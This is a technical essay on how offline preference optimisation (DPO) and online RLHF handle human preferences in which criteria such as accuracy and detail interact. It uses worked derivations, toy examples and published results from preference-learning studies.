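# Offline Preference Optimisation and Online RLHF When Preferences Depend on Several Interacting Criteria

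## What are the two ways of training, and when do criteria interact?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards answers that people judge to be good. By this stage, the model has learned to predict the next word of a large body of text, and developers have usually fine-tuned it on example answers that people wrote. They then use comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert examples.

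Developers use the comparisons in two main ways. In online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then writes new answers during training, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In offline preference optimisation, developers fit the language model directly to a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

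With both methods, a comparison combines several judgements into one. A reader may care about accuracy, detail, tone and safety, and the value of one quality may depend on another. For example, more detail improves a correct answer but can make a wrong one more misleading. The question is whether offline training misses such dependencies and whether online RLHF learns them.

### From comparisons to a reward model

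*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that much of the later work on online RLHF follows. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The labelling form also had boxes for particular faults, such as sexual content or harmful advice, but the reward model learned which qualities counted, and how they combined, from the overall rankings alone.

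To get from choices to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here x is the prompt, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring either answer, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, and DPO depends on this. The Bradley–Terry model restricts how scores turn into choices, but not how criteria such as accuracy and detail combine into a score.

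Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which outputs words, and having the network output a single number. They then trained it to lower this loss:

```
loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )
```

The labeller preferred y⁺ to y⁻, so the loss falls as the score of y⁺ rises relative to that of y⁻. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter language model, because it saved computation and because training a larger reward model could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, such reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time and those of unseen labellers 70%. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

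### Training on freshly written answers

The next step in online RLHF is to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

```
average of r(x, y)  −  β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

where the policy itself writes the answers y. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The number β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, the policy could wander off to strange answers on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

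Text consists of discrete words, so developers cannot simply differentiate this objective through the sampled answers and use reinforcement learning instead. Ouyang and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting samples and making several rounds of updates on them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm. In the language-model version, the policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. A separate value network estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual score minus the expected one. The update raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any word's probability.

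Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value network. Instead, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value network is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

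### How DPO does without the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the same KL-penalised objective in closed form and uses the solution to eliminate the reward model. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the algebra in full.

Take a single prompt. The objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

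```
log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )  −  r(x, y) / β
```

Now define Z(x) as the sum, over all possible answers, of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ). Adding and subtracting log Z(x) gives

```
log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) ] )  −  log Z(x)
```

The expression in square brackets is never negative and sums to one over all answers, because dividing by Z(x) makes it do so. It is therefore a probability distribution in its own right, and the average of the first logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The term log Z(x) does not involve the policy at all. The best policy for the reward r is then

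```
π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

In words, the ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Nobody can use this formula directly to generate text, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )  +  β log Z(x)
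```

The troublesome term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and on nothing else. A comparison always sets two answers to the same prompt side by side, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their scores, so the term appears in both scores and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Putting the policy in training in place of π_r gives the DPO loss:

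```
loss = − average of log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) )  −  β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )
```

This is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

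The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the policy can represent any distribution. Shi, Song and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) that the two routes reach equally good policies when data is unlimited and the models can represent both the true reward and the best policy. Real models and datasets don't fully meet these conditions.

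### What separates the two setups

Offline DPO and online RLHF differ in two ways that comparisons often conflate. Online RLHF uses a separate reward model, while in offline DPO the policy serves as its own. Online RLHF also trains the policy on answers it has just written, while offline DPO trains it on old answers. A developer can change either without changing the other. The clearest example is online DPO, which applies DPO to answers the policy has just written.

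Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, kept the DPO loss but replaced the fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. At each step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO update on that pair. The method does not train a reward model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treated offline and online training as the ends of a scale. They let one copy of the model write answers while another trained, and varied the number of updates between synchronisations. Synchronising after every update gives fully online DPO, and never synchronising gives the offline method. They also tested gaps of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

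For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues used a separate reward model only to label preference pairs. It scored a set of answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss did not depend on how far apart their scores were, whereas PPO and GRPO use the scores themselves to compute the update.

| Method | Source of the judgements | Answers in training | What reaches the policy |
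|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Labellers, before training | Fixed set | Which answer won |
| Online DPO (Guo and colleagues) | A larger language model, during training | Written by the current policy | Which answer won |
| Online and semi-online DPO on open-ended prompts (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Separate reward model | Written by the current policy or a recent copy | Which answer won |
| Online RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Separate reward model | Written by the current policy or a recent copy | The score |

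If PPO beats offline DPO on a task, the reason may be the reward model or the use of fresh answers. Fresh answers alone brought large gains in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Online DPO helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Additive and interacting preferences

A criterion is one quality on which people judge an answer. A preference is additive when the total score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each criterion. For example, adding detail then changes the score by the same amount whether or not the answer is accurate. Criteria interact when the effect of one on the score depends on the level of another.

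A small example is enough for most of the theory. Suppose that an answer is either accurate (a = 1) or not (a = 0), and either detailed (d = 1) or not (d = 0), and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

```
r = 2a − d + 2ad
```

An answer that is neither accurate nor detailed scores 0. Detail alone brings it down to −1, perhaps because a long wrong answer wastes the reader's time or sounds more convincing than it should. A short accurate answer scores 2, and one with both qualities scores 3. To measure the interaction, take the effect of detail in accurate answers and subtract its effect in inaccurate ones:

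```
r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 3 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 2
```

This quantity is zero for any additive score, but here it equals the coefficient on the product of a and d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one could observe its effect in people's choices. They prefer the detailed answer 73% of the time when both answers are accurate, but only 27% of the time when both are inaccurate.

Suppose we fit an additive score to the same choices, with each of the six possible pairings of the four kinds of answer equally common. The best fit gives accuracy about 2.8 points and detail exactly zero, so it predicts 50% for accurate and inaccurate answers alike. More data of the same kind would not help. A different mix of pairs would change the prediction but not correct the error. For example, if detail were compared only between answers that matched in accuracy, and four in five of those comparisons were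 between accurate answers, the additive score would predict 64% in both cases.

The closed-form policy shows the harm the mistake does when the reference model produces the four kinds of answer equally often and β = 1.

| Answer | True reward | Best policy for the true reward | Additive score | Best policy for the additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| Detailed only | −1 | 1% | 0 | 3% |
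| Accurate only | 2 | 26% | 2.8 | 47% |
| Both | 3 | 70% | 2.8 | 47% |

Both policies are accurate about 95% of the time, so a test of accuracy would hardly distinguish them. The policy that follows the true reward gives detail in most of its accurate answers and omits it from most of its inaccurate ones, while the policy that follows the additive score gives detail half the time, whether or not the answer is accurate. An evaluation that scores each criterion separately and averages the results can easily miss this difference.

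In online RLHF, the policy can learn the interaction only through the reward model. Suppose GRPO draws one answer of each kind and the reward model has learned the true rewards. The group average is 1, and the advantages are −1 for neither quality, −2 for detail alone, +1 for accuracy alone and +2 for both. Training then makes detail more likely in accurate answers and less likely in inaccurate ones. A reward model that had learned only the additive score would give detail the same weight in both cases, so the policy would not learn to treat them differently, however many fresh answers were scored.

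Some interactions change the strength of a preference without reversing it. With r = a + d + ad, detail always helps, adding one point to inaccurate answers and two to accurate ones. An additive score can rank the four kinds of answer correctly and gets only the strength of the preferences wrong (people prefer the more detailed answer 73% of the time when both are inaccurate and 88% when both are accurate). With the accurate/detailed reward used above, no additive score can even rank the answers correctly, because detail would have to both raise and lower the score. Interactions that reverse a preference are a harder test of a training method and are easier to detect in data.

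### Forms that interactions take

Much recent work on several criteria uses rubrics, which are checklists of requirements in ordinary language. A language model acting as a judge checks an answer against each item, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward. The standard rule is a weighted sum, in which each item's contribution doesn't depend on the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an answer that misses a critical requirement can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Researchers have proposed alternatives that cover many of the ways criteria interact.

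One form of interaction is a gate, where some criteria count only if others pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones and uses their weighted sum as the reward, but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5. If accuracy were essential with a weight of 0.7 and detail additional with a weight of 0.3, an inaccurate answer would get 0, a plain accurate one 0.7, and an accurate and detailed one 1, so detail would add to the reward only when the answer was accurate. This is milder than the accurate/detailed example, in which detail makes an inaccurate answer worse.

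The same rule contains a threshold. An essential score from 0.5 up to just below 1 counts as partial satisfaction. One such score lowers the reward a little, but two set it to zero, so the effect of each depends on the other. A threshold on a single criterion does not create this dependence. For example, the rule that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls binary aggregation turns each judgement into pass or fail and counts the passes. It is nonlinear in each judgement and produces many ties, but it is still a sum of separate contributions, so the criteria do not interact. A threshold makes criteria interact only if it applies to a combination of them or switches one on according to the level of another.

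All-or-nothing requirements, also called conjunctive criteria, give credit only if every member of a group holds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers them as an alternative to scoring each item separately. For two criteria the reward is the product ad, so neither quality earns anything without the other. Larger groups can contain interactions that no pair of criteria reveals. For example, if a reward requires three qualities at once and a response has none of them, adding any two leaves the reward unchanged. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a more general approach and builds a graph of the dependencies among the criteria for each query, on the grounds that a flat checklist ignores them.

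Weights can also depend on the prompt. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores answers with a weighted sum whose criteria and weights change with each instruction, and uses the scores to build preference pairs. The reward is additive within any one prompt, so the criteria interact with the prompt rather than with each other, and a model goes wrong only if it applies the same weights to every prompt. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers for their final evaluations combine prompt-dependent weights with a threshold. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally came before helpfulness, but a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

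### Trade-offs and disagreement

A plain trade-off between criteria is additive, though people often call any conflict an interaction. Under r = 2a − d, a reader wants accuracy and dislikes length, and will accept some length to get accuracy. Detail lowers the score by one point however accurate the answer is. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A weighted sum can express either priority with different weights. An interaction depends on how people value answers, not on which answers a model can write, so it doesn't matter for the definition if two qualities are hard to achieve together or if detailed answers happen to contain more errors.

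Disagreement between people is harder to tell apart from an interaction, because both can produce the same data. Suppose one labeller always gives detail an extra point and another always takes a point away, whatever the accuracy. If each judges half of every kind of pair, the pooled preference for detail is 50% everywhere, with no sign of an interaction. But if the first labeller judges the accurate answers and the second the inaccurate ones, the preference for detail is 73% among accurate answers and 27% among inaccurate ones. This is the same pattern as in the accurate/detailed example, although neither labeller's preferences contain an interaction.

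Low agreement between people does not show whether criteria interact. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two people who share the same reward and each independently choose one response with 73% probability will agree only about 61% of the time. To show that criteria interact, researchers need to measure the effect of one criterion at different levels of the other, using either the same people at each level or people randomly assigned to the levels.

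## Do people's preferences really depend on interactions between criteria?

Few researchers have measured interactions that directly. The closest thing to a large-scale test came out in October 2026 and used existing votes and awards rather than an experiment. Letting pairs of criteria interact barely improved the predictions, but the test could easily have missed some kinds of interaction. Other results, some from the same paper, suggest that the weight of a criterion can depend strongly on the setting.

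### When a sum is enough

Multi-attribute utility theory is the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, such as jobs or flats. Keeney and Raiffa (2014), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of a book that dates from 1976, deal with decisions in which no option is best on every objective. A central condition in this tradition, mutual preferential independence, holds when the ranking of options that differ on only some criteria never depends on the values they share on the others. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this condition strong separability and explains a theorem about it that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. According to the theorem, complete and transitive preferences that involve at least three criteria can be represented by a sum of separate scores, one for each criterion, if and only if the condition holds. With only two criteria,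 the theorem needs a further condition.

Ordinary preferences can break the condition. In the textbook's example, someone prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. Changing the price reverses the ranking, even though both flats cost the same each time. *Preferences and Utility*, a chapter of an AI textbook, gives simpler cases. A plane booking and a hotel booking for the same day are complements, because one is little use without the other. Two outings on the same day are substitutes if the traveller would enjoy one but not both. A language model's answers plausibly contain both complements and substitutes. An analogy and a worked example, for instance, may each help a reader, but the second adds less once the first is there.

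Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that a sum and a product can put options in the same order, because the exponential of a sum is a product. A test based only on order therefore can't distinguish criteria that multiply from criteria that add. But preference training needs more than a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the differences between scores also matter, so the two forms are no longer equivalent.

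Utility theory has a stricter test that uses gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of an answer that is both accurate and detailed or an answer that is neither. The other gives an even chance of accuracy alone or detail alone. Each quality is equally likely in both gambles, so someone with an additive utility is indifferent between them. If we treat the scores in the accurate/detailed example as utilities, the first gamble is worth 1.5 and the second 0.5. The difference is half the interaction. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced a weaker condition, under which preferences between gambles on one criterion don't depend on the level of the other. If this holds in both directions, the utility takes the form

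```
k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂
```

where u₁ and u₂ are the separate utilities of the two criteria. The plain sum is the special case k₃ = 0. Under this condition criteria can strengthen or weaken each other, but one can't reverse the effect of the other, as accuracy does with detail in the example.

Rubrics that score each item separately and add up the results assume a lot about people's preferences. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Dyer agrees that mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive score, but adds that an analyst who scores each attribute without asking about trade-offs against another implicitly assumes that the scores measure strength of preference.

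Whether criteria interact also depends on which criteria are listed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that when preferences aren't separable, the list may not capture what the person fundamentally cares about. The reward r = 2a − d + 2ad becomes a weighted sum if "both accurate and detailed" is added as a third criterion. The reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) adds up learned factors, but it computes each factor from the whole prompt and answer, so one factor can already reflect a combination of criteria. A sum over hand-picked features is much more restrictive. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assumed such a sum and acknowledged that some preferences don't break down this way. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring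 about bounciness, colour or size.

### A test on votes and awards

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, software and humour, and built 42 prediction tasks from them. The judgements came from ordinary activity, such as upvoting a story or accepting a paper. For each task, automated methods proposed criteria that might explain the outcome. Language-model judges or short programs then scored the texts on each criterion, and the team trained models to predict the outcome from the scores.

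The test for interactions, in an appendix passage headed "Where nonlinearity would have to live", covers three tasks. Two concern bounties on the question-and-answer sites Math Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, where a user offers reputation points for a good answer and decides who gets them. The third concerns upvotes for short stories on Reddit.

The team fitted increasingly flexible models to the same criterion scores. The simplest was a weighted sum. Additive splines let each criterion's contribution follow a curve, but still add the contributions up. Decision trees with two levels let pairs of criteria interact, and deeper trees allow larger combinations. The team measured each model's AUC on texts not used in training. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random preferred text above a random text that was not preferred, so guessing gives 0.5.

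| Task | Texts | Criterion scores per text | Weighted sum | Additive splines | Two-level trees | Four- and six-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Stack Exchange bounties | 23,972 | 59 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Stack Overflow bounties | 23,498 | 85 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Story upvotes | 6,600 | 60 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.643 and 0.639 |

Spangher and colleagues report that pairwise interactions raised AUC by 0.001 for the mathematics bounties, 0.002 for Stack Overflow and 0.001 for the stories. These gains are too small to distinguish from zero. On the two bounty tasks, combining all the models they tried gained 0.003 to 0.004 over their standard model, which was still within the variation between random seeds. They list no gain from splines on Stack Overflow, but the AUCs they report show an increase of 0.002, as large as the biggest interaction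 effect.

For these three tasks, a weighted sum of the scores predicts about as well as anything more complicated. The passage doesn't cover the other 39 tasks, and none of the three involves people comparing a chatbot's answers, the kind of data that DPO and reward models usually learn from.

### What a small average gain can hide

Some of the criteria may already contain interactions. One of the strongest criteria for accepted mathematics answers is "brief, inevitable, clear argument". The judge read the whole text before scoring each criterion, so a brief but unclear answer would presumably get a low score on this one. If brevity helps only when an answer is clear, this score already includes that dependence, and a weighted sum can use it.

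The team's selection of criteria may also have favoured those with additive effects. They kept the strongest criteria using sparse regression, which tends to drop those that add little to a weighted sum. In the accurate/detailed example, the additive fit gave detail no weight, so sparse regression could discard it, and no later model could then find its interaction with accuracy.

Noise also makes interactions harder to detect. When Spangher and colleagues had the judge score stories again with reworded criteria, the median reliability of the scores was 0.84. If the scores on two unrelated criteria each have that reliability, their product, taken after subtracting each one's average, has a reliability of only about 0.71.

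AUC can also miss interactions, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks the texts. If the true score were a product of positive contributions, an additive model with the right curves could reach the same AUC. The policy in preference training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so an interaction that AUC can't detect could still change what a language model learns to write.

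A rare combination can matter a great deal in training and barely affect average test accuracy. Suppose, with the same accurate/detailed reward, that 95% of the answers in the comparisons are accurate and that half of all answers are detailed, whether or not they are accurate. Both answers are inaccurate in 0.25% of random pairs, and in half of those pairs only one answer is detailed. An additive score fitted to these comparisons gives detail a value of just under one point. It picks the wrong favourite only when both answers are inaccurate and only one is detailed, which lowers its accuracy at predicting preferences by about 0.06 percentage points.

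If a policy is trained on this score, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives detail half the time, about 72% of its inaccurate answers will be detailed, compared with 27% under the true reward. When the model can't answer a prompt accurately, this affects every answer it gives to that prompt.

Spangher and colleagues found that a smaller gap between two models in average prediction can come with a larger gap in how well they choose, though their example did not involve interactions. They compared a model that used only the criteria with one that also used the text, and had each pick the best from a group of answers to the same question. On Math Stack Exchange, the two models were closer in AUC at predicting accepted answers than at predicting votes. But on accepted answers, the criteria-only model's pick matched the human choice about 7 percentage points less often than the other model's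 did, compared with about 1 point for votes. The team explain that errors matter more where the candidates' scores are close. They did not train a language model on either score, so how far reinforcement learning would magnify such errors remains untested.

### What the listed criteria leave out

The 8-billion-parameter language model that read the text predicted better than the criteria alone on nearly all the tasks. Its AUC for story upvotes was 0.792, against 0.665 for the criteria. The differences were smaller on the bounty tasks, with AUCs of 0.738 against 0.714 for mathematics and 0.811 against 0.787 for Stack Overflow.

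The language model may have done better because it combined the listed criteria in ways that the simpler models missed. To check this, Spangher and colleagues predicted its scores from the criteria, using trees that can represent interactions. Across twelve tasks, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores was only 0.56. For stories, adding the unexplained part of the language model's score to the criteria-only model raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap with the language model. For the acceptance of machine-learning papers, it closed 59%. Most of the lead on stories therefore seems to come from information that the listed scores don't contain, though unlisted qualities could still interact with one another.

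A further experiment shows that much of the missing information can be put into words. A language model wrote 60-word descriptions of the stories without seeing the votes. A model trained on the full set of descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, against 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves. Yet when the team wrote new criteria based on the stories where the old ones had predicted worst, the predictions did not improve. Perhaps readers respond to how the parts of a story work together, which separate scores don't capture. Or perhaps the descriptions mention details too specific to one story for a general criterion to cover. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

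This result is a reason to be cautious about rewards that use only a fixed list of criteria. It doesn't favour online RLHF over DPO, because an ordinary reward model and a DPO-trained policy both process the whole answer.

### Weights that change with the setting

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used data closer to the usual training data: HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. They conclude that interactions between features influence preferences. They gave reward models four extra features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Adding all four raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Each feature alone added between 0.02 and 0.06.

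Their scoring formula includes products of these features with the model's representation of the text, so it can represent interactions. But the ablation only adds whole features and doesn't compare models with and without these products. The gains from adding the features separately sum to 0.16, more than the 0.10 gain from adding them together, so the features probably provide overlapping information. This neither supports nor rules out an interaction.

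The evidence that weights depend on context is stronger. In one set of tasks, Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts the moderators of nine Reddit communities had removed. They fitted one model to each group of communities, then a separate model to each community, using the same criteria and judge throughout. For the four communities with longer posts, the AUC rose from 0.606 with the shared model to between 0.696 and 0.837 with the separate ones. For the five humour communities, it rose from 0.714 to between 0.727 and 0.802. They conclude that communities disagree about which criteria matter, and that one community may remove what another treats as normal for its genre.

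Part of the rise may come from how it was measured. The shared model had to rank posts from different communities against one another, while each separate model ranked posts only within its own. A fairer comparison would also test the shared model within each community. Still, the rise from 0.606 to as much as 0.837 is far larger than any gain from pairwise interactions on the bounty and story tasks.

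The same approach did not help on eight other tasks that the team could divide into subfields, such as stories by genre and papers by subject. This time they measured AUC within each subfield. For stories, it was 0.653 with shared weights and 0.645 with a separate model for each genre. Some of the separate models had a tenth of the data or less, which may have hidden real differences in weights. The team also tried letting the eight strongest criteria interact with the subfield, which needs less data, but this did no better than just giving the model each text's subfield. They measured that version only across whole tasks, not within subfields.

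Some reward models build in this kind of dependence. ArmoRM, released in 2024, scores an answer on several criteria and uses a small network to set their weights based on the prompt. Accuracy can then count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The design is not evidence of how often people's priorities change this way. It could reproduce differences like those between the Reddit communities only if the prompt showed which community the answer was for. Otherwise it would give every community the same weights, and their conflicting judgements would look like noise in the data.

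## Can pairwise offline training represent interacting criteria at all?

Pairwise offline training can represent interacting criteria if the policy is flexible enough. DPO can then learn, for example, that detail improves accurate answers and harms inaccurate ones. If the policy cannot represent this kind of dependence, offline DPO may produce a worse policy than RLHF would with an accurate reward model. DPO can do better than RLHF when the policy can represent the dependence but the reward model cannot.

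### How a policy stores an interaction

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the closed-form policy behind DPO holds for any reward. So for every reward, additive or not, there is a policy whose implicit reward matches that reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The policy only needs to be able to represent any distribution over the answers that the reference model can generate.

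The accurate/detailed reward, r = 2a − d + 2ad, shows where the interaction goes. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes the four kinds of answer equally often, the best policy's odds of including detail are about 2.7 to 1 in accurate answers and 1 to 2.7 in inaccurate ones. The interaction is the logarithm of the ratio between these odds:

```
log π(1,1) − log π(1,0) − log π(0,1) + log π(0,0) = 2
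```

The normalising constant cancels, and so do the reference model's probabilities, because they are all equal. If they differed, one would subtract the same expression for the reference model and multiply the result by β.

Two kinds of pair are enough to teach a policy how accuracy and detail interact. One compares a detailed answer with a plain one when both are accurate, and the other compares them when both are inaccurate. A flexible policy can match people's choices in both cases, and the DPO loss is lowest when it does. An interaction can't be seen in a single comparison, but this is also true for a reward model, which learns from the same pairs.

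Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on DPO and a broad family of related losses. If the reference model already matches people's preferences on some prompts but does badly on others, then under mild assumptions, training that improves the policy where it does badly must make it worse where it does well. In the accurate/detailed example, if the reference model already matched the best policy, DPO with β = 1 would apply the reward a second time and raise the share of answers with both qualities from 70% to 88%. KL-penalised RLHF has the same optimum, so this is not a reason to prefer it to DPO.

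### When the two routes must agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about when direct training and RLHF produce the same policy. The first assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that there is no reference model, and that the reward model and the policy can express the same scores. A policy's score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. The reinforcement-learning step replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which keeps the answers varied.

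The argument is short. Take the reward model that best fits the comparisons. Because the two models can express the same scores, its score for each answer y is log π̂(y) for some policy π̂ within reach, and π̂ is also the policy that direct training finds. Reinforcement learning then maximises

```
average of [ log π̂(y) − log π(y) ]  =  −KL( π ‖ π̂ )
```

over answers that π writes. The maximum is zero, and only π = π̂ reaches it.

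The second theorem covers DPO with a reference model. It also assumes that the policy can represent the distributions that fit the comparisons best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference model in the loss. Neither theorem depends on the number of comparisons or which answers they cover.

The two methods can agree and both be wrong. The first theorem does not assume that the models can represent the true reward, so if both can express only additive scores, both will miss an interaction in the same way. The theorems also do not address how easily each model learns from limited data. In Swamy and colleagues' own summarisation experiments, online training beat offline training even though the reward model and the policy started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons.

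### When one of the models is too limited

Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when the models differ in what they can represent. They assumed unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judged each policy by its regularised value, the usual KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward.

In the accurate/detailed example, suppose accuracy and detail must be independent under the policy, so it has only two parameters, P(accurate) and P(detailed). Let β be 1, the reference model uniform, labels unlimited and all six pairings equally common.

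The implicit reward of such a policy is additive, so DPO arrives at the additive fit described earlier, which gives detail no weight because the two comparisons that isolate it pull equally hard in opposite directions. P(detailed) stays at 0.5. P(accurate) comes out as the average chance that people prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, over the four pairings of that kind:

```
( 0.881 + 0.982 + 0.953 + 0.953 ) / 4  =  0.942
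```

The policy's average reward is 2.326 and its KL divergence is 0.472, which gives a regularised value of about 1.854.

RLHF with the exact reward maximises the regularised value itself. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

```
log-odds of accuracy = 2 + 2 × P(detailed)
log-odds of detail   = −1 + 2 × P(accurate)
```

The solution is P(accurate) ≈ 0.969 and P(detailed) ≈ 0.719, with a value of about 1.958. A policy that could represent any distribution would reach 1.976, so RLHF closes about 86% of the gap between DPO and that policy.

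RLHF does better because it weights answers by how often the policy produces them. Nearly all of this policy's answers are accurate, and detail improves accurate answers, so adding detail helps on average. DPO weights the comparison between two inaccurate answers as heavily as the one between two accurate answers, even though the trained policy rarely produces inaccurate answers.

But the policy trained with RLHF has not learned the interaction. It includes detail in 72% of accurate and inaccurate answers alike, while the best unrestricted policy does so in only 27% of inaccurate answers. Its behaviour is a better compromise between the two cases, so a higher average reward is not evidence that a policy treats them differently.

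In the reverse case, the policy can represent anything, but the reward model is additive. RLHF fits the additive score, gives detail half the time and gets 1.854, while DPO learns the interaction and gets 1.976. A neural reward model that takes the whole answer as input is unlikely to be so limited, but a rubric that combines its items in a weighted sum is additive by design. DPO avoids that limit when trained on people's overall choices, but not on pairs ranked by the weighted sum.

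The table gives the regularised value for each combination. In the online DPO column, people with the true preferences label pairs the current policy has just generated.

| Policy can represent | Reward model can represent | Offline DPO | RLHF | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | Any reward | 1.976 | 1.976 | 1.976 |
| Independent choices only | Any reward | 1.854 | 1.958 | 1.958 |
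| Any distribution | Additive rewards only | 1.976 | 1.854 | 1.976 |
| Independent choices only | Additive rewards only | 1.854 | 1.854 | 1.958 |

Online DPO does well with the restricted policy for much the same reason that RLHF does. As the policy becomes more accurate, more of the new pairs contain two accurate answers, and P(detailed) rises to about 0.73. The result depends on who labels the pairs. If simulated choices from the additive reward model replaced the human labels, online DPO would get 1.854 in the last two rows.

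### The general results

Shi and colleagues' propositions match the table, with some qualifications. When the reward model and the policy model are both adequate, RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy. When only the policy model is limited, RLHF finds the best policy that model can represent, and DPO can do as well but no better.

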